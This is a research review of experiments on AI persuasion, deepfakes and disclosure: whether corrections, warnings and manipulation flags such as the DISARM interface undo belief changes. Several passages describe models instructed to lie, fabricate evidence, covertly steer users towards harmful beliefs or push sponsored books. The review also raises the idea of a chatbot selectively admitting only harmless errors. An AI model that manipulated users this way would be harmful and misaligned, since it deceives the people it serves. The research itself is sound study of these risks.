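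Costello and colleagues do not report these gaps. If the debunked participants could stand in for people who received only the correction, the gaps would be the remaining influence of the persuasion. The correction would then have removed 7.3 of the 13.6 points that the model added in the first experiment (about 54%), and only 2.2 of the 11.9 points in the second (about 18%). These percentages would be near zero if people kept the persuader's arguments and weighed the correction against them.

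Chance is unlikely to explain the gaps, since the published statistics imply a margin of error of about 3 points on each. The differences in what the two groups heard are a bigger problem. The debunking model was allowed to lie and invent evidence, and an automated fact-checker rated 11.8% of its claims in the first experiment as plainly false. The correcting model had to use verifiable facts, which may have made it less persuasive. It also concentrated on the first model's mistakes, while the debunking model could choose the best arguments against the whole theory. Participants who had just learned that one AI misled them also had some reason to distrust the next. Any of these differences could have left the corrected group with higher ratings even if the first conversation no longer influenced them.

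However, the corrected participants also had a clearer idea of which answer the researchers wanted. If some of them lowered their ratings for that reason, the real gap is larger than the measured one.

The gaps therefore suggest residual influence but don't prove it. A fairer comparison would need a rebuttal-only group who had named similar theories, and a rebuttal that made sense to people who had never heard the false claims.

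The averages may also hide people who did not recover. If half of the participants in the first experiment were in the persuaded group, the published test statistic implies that individual changes between the first and last ratings had a standard deviation of about 21 points. If those changes followed a bell curve around the average fall of 5.8 points, about four in ten people would have finished above their starting point. Some of them would have done so only because people rarely place a slider in exactly the same position twice, but a sizeable minority may still have believed the theory more than they had before the conversation.

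### Easy conditions for a correction

The entire first experiment took participants 26 minutes on average, so their new beliefs were only minutes old when the correction began. They had no time to repeat the theory to a friend or look for more evidence of it. All of them had started out unsure, and the corrector had the transcript. The researchers report no later rating that would show whether the correction lasted.

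Costello and colleagues are right that the beliefs were correctable, but only in a fairly narrow sense. Participants had been unsure about a theory until a chatbot argued for it, and an immediate, tailored correction from an AI then lowered their average belief. This is little evidence of what would happen if the same people saw a short notice a month later, or if the chatbot had strengthened a theory they already firmly believed.

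Some of the persuader's arguments may also have survived because there was nothing false in them to correct. The model made about 13 concrete, checkable claims per conversation in the first experiment. When it argued for a theory, the fact-checker rated 26.5% of its claims as plainly false, or three or four out of 13. A corrector that followed its instructions would rebut those, but a participant might still be impressed by some of the others. (The third experiment, in which the model had to mislead people with true statements, takes this problem further.)

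The conversations had other effects that the researchers did not try to reverse. People who heard arguments for their theory became slightly more inclined to believe conspiracy theories that the conversation had not mentioned, though this came from an exploratory analysis. Their trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37 among those who heard arguments against their theory. They also rated the model's arguments as stronger and more of its information as new.

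After the correction, participants rated only the theory they had discussed. Asking them again about trust and other theories would have been easy, and the answers would matter outside the laboratory. A user who trusts chatbots more after a misleading conversation is less likely to look for a correction and more likely to believe the next false claim.

### A correction that only pushed one way

The fourth experiment used four frontier models with their standard safeguards, again with instructions that permitted lying. One, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories. Where models did persuade people, corrections reversed the increase in belief, but they did not reverse the effect of conversations that had argued against a theory.

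This looks like evidence that corrections remove false beliefs selectively. If a correction only made people distrust everything the AI had told them, it should have weakened both effects, and people who had given up a theory because of the AI's arguments would have partly returned to it.

But a simpler explanation is that the corrections gave people new reasons to disbelieve the conspiracy theories, without affecting the reasons they had acquired from the first conversation. The fact-checker classified 91% of the theories in these experiments as false and only 2% as true, so an accurate correction almost always gave people further reason to disbelieve the theory. A corrector that only argued against conspiracy theories would therefore reverse the persuasion and preserve the debunking, as happened in the fourth experiment.

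Researchers could tell these explanations apart by using conspiracy theories that turned out to be true, such as the theory that tobacco companies concealed the harm smoking does. A model would first use invented evidence to persuade people that the companies concealed nothing, and a correction would then have to raise their belief that the companies did. If it raised belief as effectively as corrections lower belief in false theories, the correction would be undoing the first model's persuasion, in either direction. The distinction matters a lot to anyone who wants to know whether a conversation's influence has gone. It may matter less to the public, because a correction that leads people to reject a false theory is useful however it works.

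### Fake videos that viewers know are fake

Corrections look less effective in research on deepfakes, which are realistic AI-generated videos of people saying or doing things they never said or did. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether a deepfake still affects viewers who know it is fake. They made their own videos, so participants could not have seen them before.

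In the first two experiments, participants watched a minute of apparently secret footage in which a local official called John Carter admitted to taking a bribe. Some first read a warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". A control group watched a version in which a slot machine drowned out the incriminating words. Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning it was impossible to say.

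In the second experiment, the average guilt rating was −0.29 in the control group and 2.14 among people who saw the deepfake with no warning, so the video raised it by 2.43 points. Among those who read the specific warning, the average was 0.62, still 0.91 points above the control group, so the warning removed about 63% of the video's influence. This estimate is rough because the three groups had only 34 to 48 members each, and the remaining influence could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.6 points. In the first experiment, people who read the warning also gave higher guilt ratings than the control group, 0.87 compared with −0.40.

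The video influenced even participants who said they believed the warning. This resembles the warehouse fire experiments, in which people remembered that the closet was empty and still blamed the paint. The video's influence may be more surprising, because the warning came first. Viewers could discount every word as they heard it, whereas the warehouse readers had to revise conclusions they might already have drawn.

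Some of the reduction may have been due to general caution. Another group was warned only that deepfake videos exist. Their average guilt rating was 0.73, almost the same as with the specific warning, although they were no more likely than unwarned viewers to think that this video was fake. The general warning also lowered guilt ratings among people who watched a genuine recording of the same scene, from 2.18 to 1.49.

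The meaning of the ratings is also somewhat uncertain. Carter was an invented character, and Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that a fake video inside a fictional story may have confused participants about what counted as evidence. A participant might reasonably assume that a story about a bribe is probably about a corrupt official, and rate him as guilty for that reason. Comparing the groups cannot rule this out, because the control group heard no confession.

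*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) tested a different story on a much larger group of 1,250 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, including a statement by a local politician complaining about the state of the roads. Most then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness named that politician as the driver. Before watching, some of them read a warning that the video "has been flagged as a deepfake" and was therefore likely to be false.

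The researchers combined ratings of the politician's guilt with answers to open questions, such as a request to summarise what had happened. The warning clearly lowered these guilt scores, but viewers who read it still scored higher than people who saw no video. This result makes the findings about John Carter more credible because it comes from a large sample and does not depend on ratings alone.

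However, some of the remaining influence may have been reasonable, because viewers were warned only that the video was *likely* to be false. They may also have thought someone must have had a reason to accuse this particular politician.

Spearing and colleagues also expected the accusation to be less convincing when the witness spoke English with an Indian accent, because earlier studies had found that listeners often rate foreign-accented speakers as less credible. Instead, the Indian-accented version led to slightly higher guilt scores, and viewers thought it less likely to be a deepfake, possibly because British viewers could more easily hear flaws in an artificial British voice. Because the accent did not make the witness less credible, this experiment cannot show whether discrediting a fake witness would have made the warning more effective.

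Both studies tested advance warnings rather than retractions. Evidence on later corrections is mixed. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study in which deepfakes reduced support for politicians and fact-checks did not fully repair the damage to their reputations. This fits the idea of belief echoes, where people accept a correction but still think less of the person it clears. Spearing and colleagues describe a more successful correction of a misleading article written by AI. A general warning that such systems make mistakes had no effect on its own, but a later correction eliminated the article's influence when people had also read the warning.

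### False memories of political scandals

An AI-generated video can also lead people to remember an event that never happened. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) tested this with 443 participants. Some watched homemade deepfakes about invented political scandals, and others received the same stories as text or artificial audio. Some participants formed false memories of the scandals, and in some cases the deepfakes reduced the share who said they would vote for the politician by up to 20%.

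The researchers then debriefed the participants. In a follow-up with 300 people, they found no lasting measurable change in beliefs or memories. This result is better than those of the warning studies, and it agrees with the earlier finding that interviewers could reverse false memories of childhood. But it does not rule out a small remaining effect, or a large one in a few people.

A chatbot could probably also plant false memories, since it can praise details and urge people to try harder to remember, as the interviewers did in the childhood experiments. Debriefing may work less well against these memories than it did in the deepfake study. People who watched a video can learn that it was the source of a false memory, but people who supplied the details themselves in answer to a chatbot's questions may find it harder to tell which details came from the conversation.

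### Chatbots that correct themselves

In the experiments so far, the correction usually came from a source other than the original one. Sen and Lee compared this with self-correction in their experiment with Drew, the friendly chatbot that told people a common health misconception. On a seven-point scale, belief fell by 2.79 points when Drew corrected itself, 3.00 when a second chatbot, Dr Kerry, gave the correction, and 2.61 when a web page did. With about 34 people in each group, chance could easily explain these differences.

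Who made the correction did affect what people thought of Drew. Participants rated its trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when it corrected itself, 4.79 when Dr Kerry corrected it and 4.76 when the web page did. Expertise ratings followed the same pattern. Those who saw Drew correct itself often described it as honest and willing to learn. One participant in Dr Kerry's group decided that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie".

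Sen and Lee recommend that social chatbots correct their own mistakes, because doing so reduces false beliefs without reducing the chatbot's credibility. But the chatbot may not deserve to keep that credibility. Their chatbot, Drew, had just given people false health information, and its correction was no evidence that its next answer would be more accurate. If users trust a chatbot more than its record justifies, a correction that preserves their trust fixes one false belief but leaves them just as likely to accept the next false claim. A manipulative system could exploit this by admitting only to harmless errors and not to those that are profitable.

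The user's relationship with the chatbot may also affect how well a correction works. Among people who saw Drew correct itself, those who felt they had disclosed more about themselves to it changed their beliefs more (a correlation of 0.38). With the other two correctors, the correlation was close to zero. The finding is fragile because each of the two chatbot groups had only about 33 people and the result is barely statistically significant. Sen and Lee also report that four measures of the relationship explained 82.5% of the differences in belief change after self-correction, which is hard to believe given a correlation of only 0.38.

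If the finding holds up, closeness to a companion chatbot helps when the chatbot makes an honest mistake and admits it. That closeness would not help the Ruth who talked to her companion every evening for a year if the companion had misled her deliberately, because the companion would have no reason to correct itself. Nor would it make a correction from her pharmacist more effective.

### Why some corrections work better than others

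These experiments don't establish that beliefs from a chatbot are easier to correct than impressions from a fake video, because the researchers used different comparisons. Costello and colleagues compared people with their own starting point, while Clark and Lewandowsky compared them with a control group. With the debunked participants as the comparison group, about 46% of the persuasion's effect remained after correction in the first conspiracy experiment and 82% in the second, versus 37% after the specific deepfake warning. The conspiracy figures are less reliable, for the reasons given earlier, but they cast doubt on any simple ranking of which is easier to correct.

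The medium is probably not the main reason the results differ. In the study of invented political scandals, deepfakes were not consistently more effective than plain text, and no measurable trace of the false beliefs or memories remained after a debriefing. If seeing a person speak made an impression that no later information could remove, that debriefing should have failed too.

The content of the correction seems more important. The label on the Carter video gave people a reason to ignore the video, but no reason to think he was honest, since somebody could fake a confession by an official who really does take bribes. Participants knew almost nothing else about him. In the conspiracy experiments, the corrector could draw on extensive evidence about real events and offer another explanation for whatever had seemed suspicious. For example, it told the participant worried about chemicals that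 the trails behind aircraft were contrails. Outside the laboratory, people are more likely to see a short label than to have a detailed conversation about everything a chatbot got wrong.

The studies also asked different kinds of questions. Costello and colleagues asked people to rate the claim an AI had just rebutted, which makes it easy to give the corrected answer. The deepfake studies asked participants to judge a person, and Spearing and colleagues also asked them to summarise events in their own words. The warehouse experiments also found more influence when they used less direct questions like these.

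Researchers could separate these explanations by presenting the same false accusation in either a video or a chatbot conversation, then following it with either a one-line notice or a full rebuttal. If the accusation kept much more influence after the notice than after the rebuttal in both media, the content of the correction would explain the difference. If the notice failed only after the video, the medium would matter.

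## Telling users about the influence

In most of the corrections described so far, people were told that a claim was false or given evidence against it. In a disclosure test, researchers tell the person only about the claim's source: that an AI wrote it, that the AI was biased, or that it served a hidden aim. The newspaper article about the company behind Ruth's chatbot was a disclosure of this kind.

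A disclosure test fits the idea of manipulation as hidden influence better than a factual correction does. Evidence about blood pressure would work equally well against an honest mistake and a lie, so it can't show whether concealment mattered. But if Ruth believed the chatbot only because she didn't know what it was for, learning its purpose should weaken her belief. The test is less useful for influence that was never hidden, such as the crash reports that frightened Tomas even though he had read the banner.

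### How far a disclosure should move a belief

Ruth's move from 20% to 60% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 6. Suppose a factor of 3 came from her trust in the chatbot, and a factor of 2 from something she could judge for herself, such as the true statement that people's bodies get used to some other drugs. The article gives her a good reason to discard the first factor, because a company with a remedy to sell would have made the claim whether or not it was true. She can keep the second factor, which moves her original odds of 1 to 4 to 1 to 2, a probability of 33%.

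So Ruth could reasonably stop at 33 after the disclosure, although a full retraction should have brought her back to 20. She might also go lower, because once she knows the chatbot's goal, she should suspect that it left out inconvenient facts, such as whether blood pressure tablets are among the drugs people get used to. How much lower she should go depends on how much she thinks it left out.

Knowing only that an AI wrote something gives people much less help in judging it. Ruth knew all along that she was talking to a machine. A reader who discovers that an AI wrote a newspaper column still doesn't know what anyone wanted the column to achieve, and may have no reason to think its arguments are any worse.

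### Before, during and after

Warning people before the conversation tests only whether they can resist influence. Telling them halfway through may undo any belief change so far, prevent further change, or both. Only a disclosure afterwards tests whether knowing about the influence is enough to undo the change.

The early warning is still useful as a comparison. Suppose belief rises from 20 to 60 among people who never learn the aim, and from 20 to 30 among people who know it from the start. A third group learns it after the conversation and falls from 60 to 45. The disclosure has removed 15 of the 40 points, but this group is still 15 points above the people who knew from the start. That remaining gap is the best estimate of what the late disclosure failed to undo. Comparing the third group with the original 20 would overstate the failure, because even people who knew the aim found some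 of the arguments convincing.

### Flagging manipulation during the conversation

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports the most encouraging result. Its researchers tested DISARM, a chat interface that points out manipulation as it happens, on 488 people in the United States. Participants asked an AI adviser about a subject such as whether overworking leads to better outcomes or whether companies generally act in their users' interests. The researchers had instructed the adviser, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, to steer people towards a harmful belief without revealing that it had an agenda.

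The chat looked ordinary to 250 participants. After the adviser's third reply, the other 238 saw a notice warning that the adviser could be manipulative, then a short tutorial. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply showed the kind of pressure it used (emotional, cognitive or social). They could click on a reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, with the name of the tactic, an explanation of how it might be affecting them and the hidden aim it might serve.

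Belief moved 15.3 points towards the adviser's goal in the ordinary chat and 3.3 points, or 78% less, with the flags. The difference was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3) after adjusting for the topic of the conversation.

The percentage may understate the benefit. The system offered participants the topics on which their belief and confidence ratings were lowest, so regression to the mean would raise the second rating a little in both groups, whatever the adviser wrote. If this accounted for 2 points of the rise in each group, the flags reduced the adviser's real effect from 13.3 points to 1.3, or by about 90%. The percentage could also overstate the benefit, because participants who had just seen warnings throughout a conversation could easily guess which answer the researchers hoped for.

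The result is mainly evidence that the flags prevented belief change. The researchers did not ask people to rate their beliefs just before the notice appeared, so nobody knows how far those beliefs had moved by the third reply. Moore and colleagues found that some people's beliefs moved a long way early in a conversation, so the flags may also have undone some change. A rating just before the notice would have helped to separate prevention from reversal.

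People who had used the ordinary chat were told about the influence afterward, in the partial debriefing at the end. Participants then rated the advice and AI assistants in general, but not the original belief, so the study can't show whether the 15-point change persisted after the debriefing.

After the debriefing, the average intention to act on the advice, rated on a seven-point scale, fell from 4.24 to 3.63 in the ordinary group and from 3.23 to 2.81 in the flagged group. People who learned the truth only at the end were still more willing to follow the advice than the flagged group had been before its debriefing. Late disclosure seems to have undone only part of the influence, although the gap may also reflect that the flagged group had seen individual tactics pointed out, and that people don't like to contradict an answer they gave a few minutes earlier.

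Few participants in the flagged group openly confronted the adviser. The researchers sorted all 1,927 of their messages by type and found no resistance in 40.5% of them. Participants challenged the adviser's motives in only 4.6% of messages and asked for sources or proof in 21 (1.1%). Those who resisted less tended to move further towards the adviser's goal, but this may be because people who are hard to persuade argue more. The flags evidently helped many people discount the advice without prompting them to check it.

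### Labels on sponsored books

A simpler disclosure had much less effect in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of real titles, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five frontier models. They had secretly and randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored.

When the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% of participants chose one. When the researchers told it to persuade people, 61.2% chose one. Another group was warned that the chatbot would promote some of the books, then talked to an equally persuasive version and saw the word "Sponsored" next to each promoted book. In that group, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book.

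The label and warning removed about 6 of the 34 percentage points that persuasion had added, but this reduction was not statistically significant. The published standard errors are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from zero to about 12 points. The labelled and unlabelled groups were also in separate studies a few weeks apart, so the comparison is a little weaker than a normal randomised one.

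The label may have failed because it marked the sponsored books, while the tactics most strongly associated with success targeted the unsponsored ones. Those tactics were adding caveats to the unsponsored books' descriptions and making the descriptions flat and unappealing. A reader who saw "Sponsored" beside a thriller learned that someone was promoting it, but not that the chatbot had undersold the four books around it. In the labelled conversations, the models also sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

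The researchers also tested whether disclosure changed behaviour. Participants had already chosen either to keep their book or to take a dollar instead, and 30% to 39% of each group had kept the book. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three groups with a persuasive chatbot. If 35% had kept it at first, about one in seven of them changed their minds.

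The researchers conclude that participants largely stood by their choices. This is true of the choice they were offered, which was to keep the book or take a dollar, but nobody could exchange the book for another one. Someone who now suspected that she would have preferred an unsponsored novel would still have kept her book if she preferred it to a dollar. Letting people choose again from the whole catalogue would have better tested whether the persuasion had worn off.

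### Influence through a person's own writing

Writing assistants are a harder case, because the user helps to write the text that influences her. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in the posts and the writers' answers to a survey afterwards.

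Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues at Cornell University later tested whether disclosure helps. Participants answered questions about issues such as the death penalty while an autocomplete tool suggested biased text. Their attitudes moved towards the tool's side by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. The researchers warned some participants beforehand that the AI would be biased, and told others afterwards that it had been. Naaman summarised the results as "nothing helped" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

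Of the groups in these experiments, the one that learned about the bias afterwards comes closest to a pure version of the disclosure test. Participants acquired an attitude, learned that a biased tool had influenced them, received no evidence on the issue itself, and kept the attitude. However, the disclosure was weak. Science News Explores' *Sneaky* compares the warning to the general disclaimers that chatbots already carry, which people have learned to ignore. About three quarters of the participants also thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced, so they may have thought a notice about bias didn't apply to what they had read.

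Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports the researchers' explanation that users in effect write the biased opinions themselves, and that writing an opinion can change a person's attitude. This fits their finding that the suggestions had more influence than ready-made arguments for the same side. A similar effect appeared in the firefighter experiments, where students who had written an explanation largely kept their belief after a debriefing. Someone who rereads her own post about the death penalty sees sentences she wrote or accepted, and it is not obvious which she should disown.

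But writing can't be the whole explanation, because the shift also appeared among people who accepted none of the suggested text. Perhaps the suggestions brought certain arguments to mind while participants were deciding what they thought. A more useful disclosure might show people the suggestions again, beside those a tool with the opposite bias would have made, so they could see which considerations had never come up.

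Even a detailed disclosure may not make people want to undo the influence. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 2,939 people to write paragraphs about their political opinions with and without AI. Readers judged the writers to be more opinionated, more competent and more socially privileged when they had used AI. The writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text when they knew about them. Their choice between paragraphs doesn't measure belief, but it shows that people can dislike the effects of an influence and still keep the result.

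### Specific and general disclosures

These results suggest that people make better use of a disclosure when it identifies the tactic and the aim. The DISARM flags marked a phrase and explained what it might be doing, and people's beliefs moved much less. The book label and the autocomplete warning said only that some influence was present, and neither had a clear effect. One of the 12 people who tried an early version of DISARM described having "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how". A general warning would have confirmed that feeling without explaining how the person was being pushed.

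The comparison is suggestive at best, because the experiments differ in many other ways. DISARM concerned beliefs about everyday life, the label experiment concerned which novel to read, and the autocomplete study concerned political attitudes. A person can also reasonably ignore a "Sponsored" label, since a sponsored novel may be just as enjoyable as any other. And DISARM combined a compulsory notice, a tutorial, tags, explanations and a running summary, so nobody knows which of them produced the effect, and the notice alone may have been enough.

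*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 2,144 Americans to receive no warning, a general warning or a pointed warning about AI bias. Each participant held an economic misconception, such as that rent control is beneficial or that tax cuts pay for themselves. In a three-round conversation, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 tried to persuade them of the view that most academic economists hold, with instructions to stay truthful. Before the conversation, one group saw a blank screen and another read that AI models have biases which their developers try to correct. Two other groups read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed. The stronger of these two warnings included a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, beside a politician from that party.

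Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who saw the blank screen. It fell by 0.93 points after the milder partisan warning and by 0.86 after the stronger one, so the warnings reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%. Both partisan warnings differed significantly from the general notice about bias.

This supports the idea that a pointed warning has more effect, but the extra detail was about a political enemy rather than a tactic, so people may have reacted to the rivalry and learned nothing useful about the conversation. Those who read the stronger warning wrote and argued more, and showed no clear sign of dismissing the AI or losing interest.

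Numbers may be another way to make a warning specific. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that such warnings reduce the bias people acquire from an AI's recommendations. In its first experiment, one group learned what percentage of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and another learned what percentage were right. Unlike a notice that an AI "may make mistakes", an error rate gives people some idea of how far to discount the next recommendation.

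A direct comparison would give everyone the same manipulative adviser and vary only the disclosure afterwards. One group would learn that the adviser may be biased, a second would learn what it was trying to achieve, and a third would see its tactics highlighted in their own conversation. A fourth group would receive no disclosure. All four groups would then rate the belief again.

### When disclosure discredits good advice

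In the experiment on economic misconceptions, the warnings made people less receptive to accurate information. Among those who had strongly agreed with a misconception, 34.4% abandoned it completely after the blank screen, compared with 22.1% after the stronger partisan warning. The warning didn't need to be accurate to have this effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison told Democrats that the training data favoured Republican sources and told Republicans the reverse, so at least one of these claims was false. A fall in belief after a disclosure may therefore show only that people became suspicious, not that a hidden influence had been sustaining the belief.

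The book experiment contains similar evidence. After the debriefing, the share of people who kept their book also fell, by 3.2 percentage points, in the group whose chatbot described every book neutrally, although placing sponsored books first had hardly affected what people chose. Among those who had used the search page, the share fell by 1.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance. So perhaps 3 points of the 5-point fall in the persuasion groups came from a general dislike of discovering that a chatbot had a commercial purpose, and only the other 2 from undoing the persuasion.

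DISARM also led participants to rate the adviser as less capable, at 4.09 out of 7 compared with 5.09 in the ordinary chat. Their agreement that AI assistants in general have their users' interests at heart fell from 4.61 before the study to 4.18 after the debriefing, but hardly changed in the ordinary-chat group. Some of this may be a sensible lesson from a bad experience. But the experiment had no honest adviser, so it can't show whether the interface would also lead people to reject good advice.

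Researchers could test whether flags help people recognize manipulation by giving some participants an honest adviser and others a manipulative one, and adding the same flags to half of each group's conversations. Suppose both advisers move belief by 15 points without flags, and the flags reduce the manipulative adviser's effect to 3. If the honest adviser's effect drops only to 14, people are using the flags to tell the two apart. If it drops to 4, the flags mostly make people distrust whatever is flagged.

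False alarms will be common outside the laboratory unless detection improves. In DISARM, the adviser planned each tactic before writing its reply, and the interface used that plan instead of detecting manipulation from the text. When two of the researchers independently labelled 100 replies, they agreed only moderately, and an automated classifier hardly agreed with them (its kappa score was between 0.01 and 0.11, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). An interface that relied on such a classifier would flag many harmless replies and miss many manipulative ones.

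Disclosure can also increase an adviser's influence. DISARM cites work by Sunita Sah, George Loewenstein and Daylian Cain, in which people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest became more likely to follow advice they distrusted. The pressure to comply is probably weaker with a chatbot, because most people care less about offending one, but a friendly AI companion might still gain influence by admitting its conflict of interest.

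### Good reasons for keeping a belief

Someone who keeps a belief after a disclosure may have found support for it that doesn't depend on the source. Suppose a chatbot persuades Tomas to buy a sponsored history of the railways. When he learns about the sponsorship, he remembers enjoying two other books by the same author and decides, with good reason, to keep this one. Another reader gives up a book she would have loved because she resents the chatbot. A researcher who counts only changed minds will record the disclosure as a success for her and a failure for Tomas.

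Researchers can test whether an adviser's influence outlasts its disclosure by choosing the direction of the influence at random. Asking people for their reasons isn't enough, because the firefighter students had reasons too. An adviser would steer half of the participants towards a belief and the other half away from it. The researchers would then reveal the aim to everyone and ask them to rate the belief again. Reasons that people would have had anyway should be equally common in both halves, so if the first half still believes the claim more strongly, the difference must come from the conversation. Part of that difference may be legitimate, because the two halves will have heard different facts. Researchers could find out how much by including groups that know the aim from the start.

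The book experiment already has the random assignment needed to measure whether influence remains after users are told about it. The researchers randomly selected one book in five to be sponsored, so readers who were no longer influenced should pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. If people chose again from the whole catalogue after the debriefing and 45% still picked a sponsored book, the chatbot would still account for the choices of roughly 25 readers in 100. The researchers could not tell which 25, and any of those readers might have a good reason for wanting the book.

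## Belief change over weeks and months

Nearly all the corrections and disclosures described so far reached people within an hour of the conversation that influenced them. Outside the laboratory, weeks may pass before anyone contradicts a chatbot. In that time a belief may fade by itself, or the user may keep discussing it with the chatbot and become more attached to the belief. Researchers have measured this fading in several large experiments. Prolonged use is much harder to study, because participants drop out, talk to other people and use other chatbots.

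### How much of a change remains

Researchers often express persistence as a share of the original effect. If a persuaded group rates a policy 10 points higher than a control group on the day of the conversation and 4 points higher a month later, 40% of the effect has persisted.

In the first of their three large British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people a month after a political conversation with GPT-4o and found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) attributes a higher figure for Britain, "around half", to David Rand, a senior author of the study. According to Rand, about a third of the effect remained after a month in a separate American experiment. Before the 2024 presidential election, chatbots in that experiment had moved supporters of Donald Trump almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris on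 a 100-point scale, and a third of that is little more than one point.

A larger share of the effect lasted in an experiment on immigration policy. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, initially moved attitudes by 0.363 scale points, and that 0.206 points, or 57%, remained after five weeks. The published standard errors are compatible with a remaining share of anywhere from about 40% to 75%, and about a third of the 5,198 participants did not return for the follow-up. A video of a human advocate was about as persuasive as the chatbot, both initially and after five weeks, so this experiment gives no reason to think that beliefs last longer when they come from an AI.

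Persuasion seems to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If an effect shrank by the same proportion every month, the 40% remaining after one month would fall to 16% after two and 1% after five. But in the comparison with expert persuaders, 15% of the AI's original effect remained after five to ten months (1.9 of 12.9 points). Even the bottom of the confidence interval, 0.4 points, is about 3% of the original effect. The two studies used different models and topics, so they can't establish how the rate of fading changes over time. The average would level off if a small minority kept nearly all of their change, and those people would be most worth testing for lock-in.

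*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) scored whether each person's moral judgements had moved in the direction the chatbot argued for, and found that the effect persisted for at least two weeks.

Conversations that correct false beliefs may have more lasting effects. *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues in which tailored conversations with a model lowered belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, with effects that persisted two months later. In the paper's own experiment, participants talked to a chatbot about the financial misconception they held most strongly and about a neutral statement with no right answer. On a scale from −100 to 100, belief in the misconception fell by about 30 points more than belief in the neutral statement, and the change was still present ten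 days later.

It isn't clear why these changes should last longer than political ones. One possible reason is that people who give up a conspiracy theory may rarely hear anyone defend it again, while people who change their minds about immigration go back to the same newspapers and friends. The financial study also has a much shorter delay than the political ones, so it may have ended before the effect faded much. Its participants moved towards the middle of the scale without rejecting the misconception, so they might have been easy to persuade of it again.

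A lasting correction doesn't necessarily make people better at judging new claims. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* reports a month-long study in which 67 people judged whether news headlines and their pictures were real or fake, first alone, then with help from an AI, and then alone again with new items. The AI's help raised accuracy by an average of 21%. But when people judged the new items alone afterward, their accuracy was 15.3% lower in week 4 than at the start of the study.

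The researchers interpret this as a sign of dependence, and it may be one. But accuracy in the tests taken before the AI's help did not change significantly over the month, and it should have fallen too if participants had lost the underlying skill. They may instead have been tired by the end of each session, or have stopped trying once they were used to an assistant that did the work. The sample is small, and each unassisted test had only a few items.

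New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes more hopeful evidence. The experiments on conspiracy theories about two attacks on American political figures suggest that one debunking conversation could make people less susceptible to theories about later events. The two results are compatible, because learning to distrust a certain type of story is different from learning to spot a fake photograph.

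### Why a lasting belief may not be locked in

A belief can last because it is well founded. Suppose a chatbot persuades Tomas that he shouldn't sell all his shares whenever the market falls, and he still thinks so a year later. A good explanation should have that result. Yet he might change his mind within a minute if an adviser pointed out that he would need the money next month. His belief is persistent but reversible, because it still responds to evidence.

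None of the follow-ups described above tested for lock-in, because nobody argued for the other side before the second rating. Researchers could test for it at the one-month follow-up by giving the same rebuttal to a randomly chosen half of the persuaded group and a randomly chosen half of the control group. For example, the persuaded group might be 8 points above the control group before the rebuttal. If the two halves that read it ended at the same level, the change had lasted a month but was still easy to undo. If the 8-point difference remained, it might be lock-in, and researchers could then try better evidence or a more trusted source.

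The evidence also has to be in a form the person can use. In their third experiment, Ross, So and Lo either matched the complexity of a chatbot's arguments to how much participants said they knew about finance or deliberately mismatched it. Matched arguments lowered belief in a misconception by about 54 points on the 200-point scale. Arguments pitched well below the participant's level lowered it by about 29 points less than matched ones, and participants found them less convincing. A researcher who tested only the simpler arguments might have concluded that these beliefs were hard to change, when the arguments were just too simple for the participants.

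A belief that fades can still do lasting harm if people act on it first. Voting is the clearest example. Rand estimated that about one in 25 respondents in the American experiment changed their answer about how they would vote if the election were held that day. He noted that intentions are different from actual votes. But if any of them had voted that way the next morning, their votes would have counted in full, even if most of the persuasion had worn off a month later. A study of long-term influence therefore needs a record of what people did and when, as well as a second rating.

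### When the correction fades first

Corrections can also wear off. A person may remember a claim for longer than she remembers reading that it is false. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* cites research on the illusory truth effect, in which repeating a claim makes it easier to process and so makes it seem truer, even to people who know the subject well. A correction that repeats the claim could contribute to this effect, although Prike and colleagues found no such harm after a week in their experiments.

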